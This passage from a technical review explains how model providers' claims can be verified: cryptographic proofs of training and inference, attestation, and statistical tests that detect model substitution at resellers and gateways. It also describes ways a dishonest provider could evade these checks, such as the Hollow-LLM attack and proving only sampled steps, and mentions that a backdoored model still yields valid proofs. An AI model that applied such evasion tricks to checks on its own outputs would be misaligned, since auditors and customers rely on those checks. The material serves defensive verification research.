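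Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of the training steps. Throughout training, the provider would commit to intermediate results, and the auditor's device would record hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor would later choose steps for the provider to repeat and prove. The traffic records would make it harder to fabricate a training run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate found that existing methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. They have not built it yet, list 13 open problems, and expect a working prototype to take about three years. The first version would exclude reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many of today's largest models.

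### Proving only the finished model's score

In October 2026, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoided the cost of proving each step by leaving the training out of the proof altogether. Their protocol tests the finished model:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on medical text, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The provider commits to its weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts. The provider can no longer train on them without breaking its commitment.
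4. The provider runs the committed model once on the texts and proves its score without revealing the weights.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score falls within the range.

The proof covers a single forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into predictions. It doesn't include any training steps, so the work needed to certify a model doesn't depend on how many steps it was trained for.

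| Task, for a test text of 512 tokens | Models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 138–206 seconds | About 27–31 minutes |
| Proving the score | 41–59 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Checking the proof | About 0.4 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

The proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. Liang and colleagues cite a newer figure of about 15 minutes to prove one step with Kaizen, on a model about a hundredth of the size.

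To get the proving times, the researchers timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added the results. Nobody has timed a complete proof for a real model. Proving time also grows with the amount of test text. If each text took 131 seconds, testing the largest model on 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours.

A valid certificate proves that the committed weights, run through the declared architecture, achieve the stated score on the auditor's texts. The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the provider would need separate evidence that its released model behaves like this copy.

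The certificate does not establish how the provider obtained the weights. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which further training on biomedical papers reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor might therefore accept any loss below 1.1 as evidence of medical training. But a provider could obtain an equally valid proof by training on stolen patient records or by copying a competitor's model.

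An auditor can use the protocol to check for a particular document, since an unusually low loss on it suggests that the model has memorized it. Choi and colleagues observed that models gradually forget individual passages, so a normal loss does not show that the document was absent from the training data. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT ("zero-knowledge proof of training") is more like a private test of the model than a record of its training. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating its certificate as a guarantee of a model's origin.

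### What each method would reveal and detect

A training transcript is most useful to a regulator with legal access to the data, especially if the regulator can choose which segments to repeat. An outsider without that access has no practical way yet to check the full training history of a very large model.

| Method | What the verifier sees | Who or what needs to be trusted | Would it expose omitted data? | Would it expose extra data? |
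|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, and the data for repeated steps | The verifier, to keep secrets, and a check that forgers can defeat | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Training transcript | Data, weights and code, possibly only on a guarded cluster | The verifier or the cluster, to keep secrets | Usually | Large additions, but not small ones |
| Training Witnesses | Hashes and fingerprints of each step, and the final weights | The recording program on the provider's machines | Yes, if it affects enough steps and the verifier has the declared data | Yes, if it affects enough steps |
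| Zero-knowledge proof of every update | Commitments and a proof | The cryptography and the proving software | Yes, compared with the committed dataset | Yes, compared with the committed dataset |
| zkLLMPoT | The architecture, the score and a proof | The cryptography and the proving software | No | No |
| Training in a TEE that measures the data | Hashes and a quote | The chipmakers and the measuring software | Yes, compared with the expected hash | Yes, compared with the expected hash |

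## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an output

Proofs of training concern how a provider made its weights. A provider can use similar mathematics to prove what the weights produced. It first publishes a commitment to the weights. For a particular answer, it then proves that these weights, run on the customer's prompt, gave exactly that text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

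y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, W is the committed weights, and r is a seed that fixes any random choices. F is the procedure, known to the verifier, for running the model.

The verifier needs the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof, but not the weights. The provider does the full calculation, and the verifier tests it at a few random points. The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip, so there is no hardware signing key to steal. To forge a Sable proof, an attacker would have to break a hash function or pass the random tests by luck, which is so unlikely that the verifier can ignore it.

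### A random check of a matrix product

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Take two small ones, written row by row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B. The bottom right entry, for example, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The whole product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

Suppose the provider claims that the last entry is 51. The verifier can test the claim with a vector, a short list of numbers such as (1, 1). Multiplying B by this vector gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by the result gives (41, 93). But multiplying the claimed product by (1, 1) gives (41, 94), so the claim is false.

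The vector (1, 0) would miss the error. Both calculations give (19, 43), because the zero cancels the column that contains the wrong entry. A provider that knew the vector in advance could hide its errors this way, so the verifier has to choose it at random after the provider has fixed its claim. In this example, the check misses the error only if the second number in the vector is zero. If the verifier picks that number from two billion possible values, the chance of that is one in two billion.

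The check also takes much less computation than repeating the work. Multiplying two 5,120 × 5,120 matrices by the standard method takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the random check takes about 79 million.

### Finite fields and sumcheck

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers below some prime p. Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p, so 60 + 50 = 9 modulo 101. Results are always exact and never grow beyond a fixed size, and the verifier can pick a value at random with every value equally likely.

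The drawback is that different numbers can look the same. Modulo 101, 151 equals 50, so a provider could pass one off as the other. Sable uses the prime 2,130,706,433, which is small enough for fast arithmetic, but some sums inside a large model reach half that size. Solberg therefore proves limits on the intermediate numbers so that none wraps around. In one test, the verifier rejected a forged calculation that relied on wrapping, but accepted it once Solberg removed the relevant limit.

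Another problem with the random vector check is that the verifier needs both matrices, and B may contain secret weights. A method called sumcheck reduces what the verifier needs to a single value computed from each matrix.

It starts by turning each matrix into a formula. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and let C be the product:

A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k

B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j

C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

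C(1, 1), for example, gives the bottom right entry, 50. The formulas also give values at positions outside the matrices, such as row 2. If the provider claimed 51 instead of 50, the last term of C would be 5ij, and the formula would give a different result at almost every position. One random position can therefore test all the entries together. Modulo 101, the check works like this:

1. The verifier picks a random position, such as i = 2 and j = 2, and calculates C(2, 2) = 89 from the claimed product.
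2. By the rules of matrix multiplication, 89 must equal A(2, k) × B(k, 2) added up for k = 0 and k = 1. The provider sends this product as a formula, g(k) = (5 + k)(7 + 2k) = 2k² + 17k + 35.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 35 + 54 = 89.
4. The verifier picks a random k, such as 2, and calculates g(2) = 77.
5. The provider supplies A(2, 2) = 7 and B(2, 2) = 11. Their product is 77, as it should be.

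With the false entry, C(2, 2) would be 93, and the provider would need a false formula whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 93. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so the false one would pass step 5 for at most two of the 101 possible values of k. Sable picks from about 2¹²⁴ values instead of 101.

Larger matrices need more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so 8,192 terms take only 13 rounds. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how proof systems link a model's layers. The verifier starts from the claimed output, and sumcheck turns a claim about one layer's output into a claim about the output of the layer before it. This continues back to the prompt, which the verifier knows. The only claims left are about the weights, such as B(2, 2) = 11.

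### Confirming a value of the secret weights

A polynomial commitment lets the verifier check these last claims. The provider commits once to the formula for its weights. It can later prove the formula's value at any position the verifier picks, but it cannot switch to a different formula.

Sable does this by encoding the weights at twice their original length with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of two different sets of weights differ in more than half of their positions. Sable then hashes the encoding into a Merkle tree. In each proof, the verifier checks the encoding at 153 random positions, and a provider that had used different weights would almost certainly fail at least one check.

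*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) uses a different commitment, which makes proofs shorter but requires a setup in advance. Anyone who kept the secret number from that setup could forge proofs, so the design requires some trust in whoever ran it.

### Lookup tables for softmax and rounding

Formulas of this kind handle addition and multiplication well. But language models also round numbers and use softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into shares. Benno and colleagues explain that these steps often account for most of the proving work when a proof system writes them as equations. They put the overhead of general-purpose proof systems at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the original computation.

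Using a public lookup table takes less computation. Suppose the table lists 1,000 × e⁻ˣ rounded to whole numbers, so that 0 gives 1,000, 1 gives 368, 2 gives 135 and 3 gives 50. For the scores 4, 3 and 1, the model subtracts each from the highest score to get 0, 1 and 3. It looks these up to get 1,000, 368 and 50, then divides each by their total to get shares of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The provider then has to prove that every pair it used, such as (1, 368), appears in the table.

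Sable proves this for many lookups at once with a method called LogUp. Suppose a table contains 2, 5 and 7, and the model looked up 5 twice and 2 once. Then

1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2)

The left side has one term for each lookup. The right side has one term for each table entry the model used, multiplied by the number of times it was used. If the provider had used 6, which is not in the table, the left side would include 1/(Z − 6), and no term on the right could match it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z.

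A provider could also exploit the finite field here by using the false value p times, because the terms would then add up to p/(Z − 6), which is zero modulo p. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so Solberg divides them into chunks of at most about a billion.

Tables also handle rounding. To show that 1,237 ÷ 16 rounds to 77, the provider proves that 1,237 = 77 × 16 + 5 and uses a table to prove that the remainder is between −8 and 7. If it claimed 76 or 78 instead, the remainder would be 21 or −11.

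### From a conversation to a file

So far, the verifier has had to send random numbers while the provider builds the proof. A customer could not use a record of this exchange to convince a regulator, because the regulator would not know whether the numbers were random.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes. At each step, the provider hashes the claim and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result as the next random number. The provider cannot design a false formula around a known value of k, because changing the formula changes k. Anyone can recompute the hashes later, so the customer can pass the proof on as a file.

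A forger could privately try many false proofs until the hashes came out favorably. Solberg puts the chance of success at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 1 in 550 billion chance of success.

The file may still reveal something about the weights. In the small example, the verifier learned that B(2, 2) = 11. With four such values at suitable positions, the verifier could work out all of B. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by adding random masks. Jolt Atlas, for example, sends commitments in place of the values and combines the real calculation with a random one that satisfies the same rules.

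Sable has no masks. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct every weight, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

### Why the model has to use whole numbers

GPUs usually run models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the calculations. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model ranks first, which affects everything it writes afterwards. A proof needs one exact answer, so Solberg defines a version of the model that uses only integers, with weights from −127 to 127, and fixes every rounding step.

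The provider has to serve customers from the whole-number version of the model, whose outputs it can prove, because the original would give some different answers.

The whole-number version is less accurate. On Wikipedia text, its top prediction for the next token matched that of the original Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's. FP8, a common 8-bit format, raised perplexity by only 0.7%.

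Solberg also tested two Qwen3 models, whose whole-number versions scored 1.4 to 1.7 points below the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Ordinary 8-bit versions stayed within half a point of the originals on GSM8K. Part of the whole-number versions' loss came from a change in style. The whole-number Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original, and answers in that style were correct less often.

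Lookup tables probably cause little of this loss. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) replaced softmax and similar functions with tables of 65,536 entries, which changed perplexity by less than 0.0001. Coarse rounding is a more likely cause. Solberg traces about a third of Qwen2.5's loss to the 8-bit numbers used to determine how much attention each earlier token gets. More precise numbers would recover that third but make proving an estimated 30–68% slower.

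The whole-number version also needs its own serving software. Solberg's software generated text slightly faster than a standard FP8 server when handling one request at a time, but with 32 requests at once it generated text at 79% of that server's speed and took about 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

### From 13 billion to 400 billion parameters

zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took 803 seconds on one GPU to generate a proof for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepProve* that zkLLM covers only certain parts of the process, such as softmax, rather than the generation of a complete answer.

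Qu, Sun and colleagues followed with *zkGPT*, a system for the much smaller GPT-2. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran it on a 192-core machine, proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as generating them.

Part of the problem was that a language model writes one token at a time. If each token needs its own proof, a 500-token answer needs 500 proofs. Newer systems wait until the answer is complete and then run the model once on the prompt and answer together. The model's prediction at each position depends only on the text before it, so this single run gives every prediction, and the provider can prove them all together.

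*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used this method to prove a 512-token GPT-2 transcript 767 times faster than zkGPT. It also covers agents that use outside tools, with extra proofs that the tool results are authentic. The complete proof for one run of a coding assistant took about 100 seconds.

DeepProve, published in June 2026, also proves complete answers. It handles GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3, and a verifier can check a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised its speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

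| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per proof |
| zkAgent, 2026 | GPT-2 | 0.40 seconds per token |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 | 0.34 seconds per token |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | 0.70 seconds per token |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.023 seconds per token |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 0.009 seconds per token |

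The researchers used different hardware and proved different claims, so the table shows the scale of the progress rather than a ranking.

Sable proved that a 4,096-token text came from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU, for about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. For texts of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running this model. That comparison uses Solberg's own serving software, which processes prompts more slowly than standard software, so the ratio would probably be higher for a provider with a well-tuned server.

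Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) presented FlashProve. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They mention possible uses such as consumer products, internal security, and checking whether AI companies comply with limits on the pace of development.

FlashProve works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100. It reaches this speed by processing 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together, so a customer would wait nearly four minutes for a batch to finish.

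Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights, but the masks that protect them cover a limited number of proofs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the provider spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time per token as running the same model on an ordinary server, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

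The FlashProve team used the proof checker Lean to prove that its protocol accepts true claims, rejects false ones and keeps the model's weights hidden. Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean formalization and the running code match. No formal proof covers the program that generates the cryptographic proofs. An error in that program could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

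### What Sable and FlashProve prove

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked | Every token of the reply | By default, one token that follows a 1,024-token text |
| Random choice of tokens | Checked | Not checked, according to Solberg |
| A reply that the provider cut short | Fails | Passes as a shorter reply |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Secret weights | Not protected | Protected |
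| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 19 seconds | About 21 seconds |

By default, a FlashProve proof shows that the committed model would rank a certain token first after a given text, but not where that text came from. A provider could generate the first 99 tokens of a reply with a cheaper model and prove only the hundredth. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but a token can pass its looser test without being the model's first choice.

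Many services draw each token at random, favoring likelier tokens, instead of always picking the likeliest one. Sable covers this draw and bases its seed partly on a nonce from the customer, so the provider cannot try seeds until it gets an answer it likes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes FlashProve as also covering random draws with a fixed seed, which conflicts with Solberg's account.

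Smaller proofs may be possible. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, another new prover, handles Gemma 4 31B on one H100 at 53 to 77 tokens per second. Its proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and take less than a second to verify. But the announcement does not name the proof system, so outsiders cannot yet assess its security.

### Proofs for an ordinary floating-point server

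Song objects that providers do not serve whole-number models. An honest provider that keeps serving its usual model will sometimes give answers that differ from the whole-number version's, and it will be unable to prove those answers. The pattern of missing proofs could also reveal something about the model's hidden calculations.

FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, leaves the server's arithmetic unchanged. The server records intermediate results as it runs. Once the answer is finished, the provider commits to these results and proves a random sample of the steps. Each sampled step passes if its result is within the rounding error that hardware could produce in an honest computation. Each check starts from the server's recorded numbers, so small errors do not accumulate across steps. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honestly computed steps failed.

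Sampling weakens the claim, because with the default settings a provider could skip or falsify just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Song argues that the default settings still expose realistic forms of cheating, because a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly every step wrong. Lowering the share that could go undetected from half to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as long.

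Song also excludes some tricks designed specifically to defeat the system. In one, the provider discards most of its work on the earlier part of a text in a way that looks consistent at each sampled step. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the computation needed to process a prompt. How much this would harm the answers is unclear.

Even with sampling, proving one answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore suggests proving no more than 1% of answers, which would roughly double a provider's total computation.

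Random audits of this kind could still deter cheating if the provider has to commit to every answer before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. If the provider cheated on one answer in ten and the auditor picked 100 at random, the chance of picking no false answers would be about 0.003%. The auditor would have to count a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the provider could claim a technical fault whenever the auditor picked a false answer.

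### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof connects an answer to a commitment but does not show that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute Sable's commitment. The verifier also needs the correct lookup tables from an independent source, because a provider that supplied its own could change what the model computes.

Secret weights are harder to identify. Song describes Hollow-LLM, an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a provider commits to a model that looks large but consists mostly of zeros or other trivial weights. The proofs are valid, but the model needs only a fraction of the expected computation. An auditor could guard against this by testing the model and signing the results together with the model's commitment, much as in the attested audits described earlier.

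The proof also covers a particular input, which may not be what the customer typed, because many providers add hidden instructions called a system prompt. In Sable, the check fails unless the customer sees the whole input, including any system prompt. FlashProve-Next lets the provider commit to a secret system prompt and prove that it used the same one each time, but the customer still does not know its contents.

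None of these systems can show that the committed model is safe or that its answers are true. If the model contains a backdoor, the provider can generate a valid proof for a harmful answer as easily as for a harmless one. The proof for an agent might show that a search result came from a certain website, but the website could be wrong.

The proofs do not protect the prompt from the provider either. Wang points out that the provider has to read the prompt to run the model. It could keep a copy and still produce a valid proof, so a hospital that wants to hide patient records from its provider would also need a TEE or another privacy technique.

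## Statistical checks for a substituted or altered model

Few providers offer attestation or cryptographic proofs. Customers of other providers can still test the answers they receive for signs that a different model produced them. These tests give probabilistic evidence, and researchers have used them to measure how common substitution is.

### What researchers found at resellers and gateways

Some companies resell access to well-known models without the developer's permission, often in countries the developer does not serve. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 research papers had used 17 such resellers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three resellers, 24 endpoints in all. They sent each endpoint a set of probing questions and compared the answers with a library of answers from known models. At 11 of the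 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the right model, but unusually poorly.

Not all 11 mismatches look like attempts to save money. Four matched a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, but it scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which is surprisingly good for such a small model. The check that matched it to GLM-4-9B may have correctly detected a difference but named the wrong substitute.

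An endpoint can also pass the identity test and still give worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers but answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested 10 commercial gateways, which offer several companies' models through one interface. They trained classifiers on answers from official services, then collected 275 answers per model from each gateway. The classifier recognized 97% of the official service's GPT-5 answers as GPT-5's. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, that figure ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below half for three of them.

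The newest study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers asked 20 services questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the developer differed from the official service on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated 35 of the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven results changed.

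These studies show that substitution occurs, or something much like it, but they do not show how common it is across the market because none tested a random sample of services.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers that did not fit the published weights. Some alterations are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Providers can use the same tests to find such errors in their own systems.

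### Why honest machines disagree

A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can rerun the model and compare the results. But rounding can make the results differ even when both machines run the same model, as it does in training, because the order of the additions varies.

That order can change with the number of requests a server processes together in a batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Different batch sizes can require different kernels, the small programs that carry out each step on the GPU. The order also varies with the type of GPU, its software version and the number of GPUs that share the work.

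A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If "big" has a logit of 14.02 and "large" has 14.01, a rounding difference of 0.02 is enough to reverse their order. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changes in batching alter a token only rarely, and mostly in such near ties. But *LLM-42* (2026) notes that whole answers diverge after the first altered token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

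Some newer serving software removes this variation. *Vosti* (2026) produces exactly the same logits for a request however busy the server is, and machine-checked proofs support this. MarginGate rechecks only the near ties, which made up 15% to 19% of the steps in tests on two models. If the provider and the verifier both used such software on the same hardware, the verifier could check for an exact match. In practice they often use different GPUs, so the verifier has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

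### How DiFR scores an answer

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", limits the disagreement in two ways. First, instead of generating its own answer, the verifier runs the model once on the prompt and the provider's answer together to get the model's choice at each position, as the newer proof systems do. One altered token therefore does not spoil the comparison for the rest. A single pass also takes less GPU time, since GPUs typically process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate new text.

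Second, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. To choose a token at random, serving software usually uses the seed to generate a random number for each logit, adds it to the logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Two machines with the same seed and nearly the same logits should therefore almost always pick the same token. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, honest machines agreed on more than 98% of tokens.

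Suppose the verifier's model gives "cat" a logit of 5.0 and "dog" 4.6, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so the verifier expects "dog". A provider running a compressed version of the model might have logits of 5.3 and 4.4. With the same random numbers, its totals are 5.4 and 5.3, so it picks "cat". The verifier's score for this token is the gap between its own two totals:

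score = (ℓ[dog] + T × g[dog]) − (ℓ[cat] + T × g[cat]) = 5.5 − 5.1 = 0.4

Here ℓ is the verifier's logit, g is the random number, and T is the temperature (1 in this example), which controls how random the choice is. If both had picked "dog", the score would be zero. An ordinary rounding difference usually gives a score close to zero, because it changes the choice only when the totals are nearly equal. The verifier caps very large scores so that one odd token cannot dominate the average.

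### Setting the threshold

One token gives too little evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over a batch of tokens. It first collects scores from machines it knows are running the unaltered model, including every type of GPU and software it accepts. It then sets a threshold so that few batches from the unaltered model have an average above it.

Researchers often summarize such a test by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. Karvonen and colleagues focus on the part of the curve where at most 1% of honest batches cause an alarm.

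If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate, a regulator that checks 10,000 batches from honest providers should expect about 100 false alarms. If it also checks 20 batches from a dishonest provider and catches them all, only 20 of its roughly 120 alarms will be genuine. Requiring a second failed check on fresh answers would reduce the 100 false alarms to about one if the errors were independent. They might not be, because an unusual GPU that caused the first alarm could easily cause the second.

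Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and about a million tokens for each setup. It detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, roughly the length of one long answer. Smaller changes required more text:

| Change by the provider | Two models with 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with different types of GPU |
|---|---|---|
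| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand tokens | Not reliably detected |

Small changes are hard to detect because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time. Changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B were the hardest to detect because its outputs differed more between machines running the unaltered model. When the verifier and the provider used the same type of GPU and the same software, DiFR detected every change in the table for this model too.

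For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers also left one honest program out of the main comparison. Its rounding differences were about as large as the effect of compressing the model's memory, so accepting it would have meant accepting the compression too. The verifier has to decide whether to accept such a program before it can set a threshold, and statistics alone cannot settle that decision.

A simpler test measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are on average and needs no shared seed. But a provider with a compressed model can adjust the temperature until the average looks right. After this adjustment, the simpler test did little better than guessing, while DiFR still worked.

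vLLM, a popular serving program, already lets a request specify a seed. With a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest token and no seed is needed. Anyone who can run an open model can therefore check a provider of that model today.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

A verifier can reach a conclusion from fewer tokens if the provider also sends some of the numbers the model computed internally. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the largest values from the last layer before the output, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. Its fingerprint for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B takes 258 bytes, while storing the whole layer would take 262 kilobytes.

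Storing each value normally means storing its position too. TOPLOC avoids this by finding a polynomial that passes through all the points. For example, if position 1 has the value 5 and position 2 has the value 7, the points lie on the line y = 3 + 2x. The provider sends only the numbers 3 and 2. The verifier runs the model itself, finds that positions 1 and 2 have the largest values, and puts 1 and 2 into the formula to get the provider's values. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points, using arithmetic on whole numbers. Its 128 two-byte coefficients take up 256 of the 258 bytes.

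In tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, and checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. But Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC misses smaller changes, such as quantization, because it uses a single threshold for all models. They propose a different fingerprint, which compresses the whole layer into a few numbers using a random formula that is not secret and that both sides know. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32.

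Neither fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text, because a provider could run the advertised model on text from elsewhere, as with the committed internal features described earlier. This would save little money, but it would let the provider tamper with the answer. DiFR's token scores do not have this weakness, because the evidence is the text the customer received.

### Comparing answers without the weights

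Without the weights, a verifier can compare a suspect service's answers with those of a service it trusts, usually the developer's own.

Bruckner found that one-word answers are enough to tell many models apart. When asked to choose at random, language models give some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times. Bruckner put 10 questions of this kind to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, and collected 326,047 answers for $34.44.

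He measured the difference between two sets of answers on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. Two halves of the same model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and two different models by 0.46. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the AUC was 0.971. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of honest claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 questions, the error rate rose to 10.6%.

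These error rates are low enough for choosing which services to investigate further, but too high to support an accusation. The AUC also fell to 0.880 when the trusted answers came from a different provider. In 10 of 34 cases, two providers of the same model differed more than the most similar 5% of different models did. Bruckner notes that updated weights or permitted compression could explain such differences. The method excludes models whose hidden reasoning cannot be turned off, because their answers no longer come directly from a single pass through the model.

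A provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model, so that most of its answers are genuine. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test for this called IRIS, which asks for random numbers or strings and estimates in advance how many requests it will need. When 30% of the answers came from a substitute, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that the test could tell apart well. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which the researchers attribute to quantization and differences in kernels. A customer who uses the test would therefore still have to work out which differences matter.

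### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL*, published by TokenRhythm Technologies in October 2026, describes a test meant to ignore honest differences between providers. The suspect service only has to supply text, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to score it, so the test works only for open models or with the developer's help.

The test uses the fact that a provider's settings affect all of its answers, whereas occasional substitution affects only some. It works as follows:

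1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. It runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how much more surprising the text is than the model's own text would normally be.
3. It finds the one temperature that brings the average surprise of the whole batch as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
4. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
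5. It compares the count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate setups, which the auditor has run itself.

In one part of the study, the threshold allowed five surprising answers out of 200. A provider that used the other model for 10% of its answers would send about 20 from that model, though not all of them would be surprising.

The researchers tested 26 endpoints they considered honest, which served two open models. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When they replaced 10% of the answers with those of another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

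The test almost always failed in one setting, where answers were long and the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B running on its developer's own platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B. It detected at most 7% of these cases, even when the auditor collected 400 answers and a quarter of them came from the older model.

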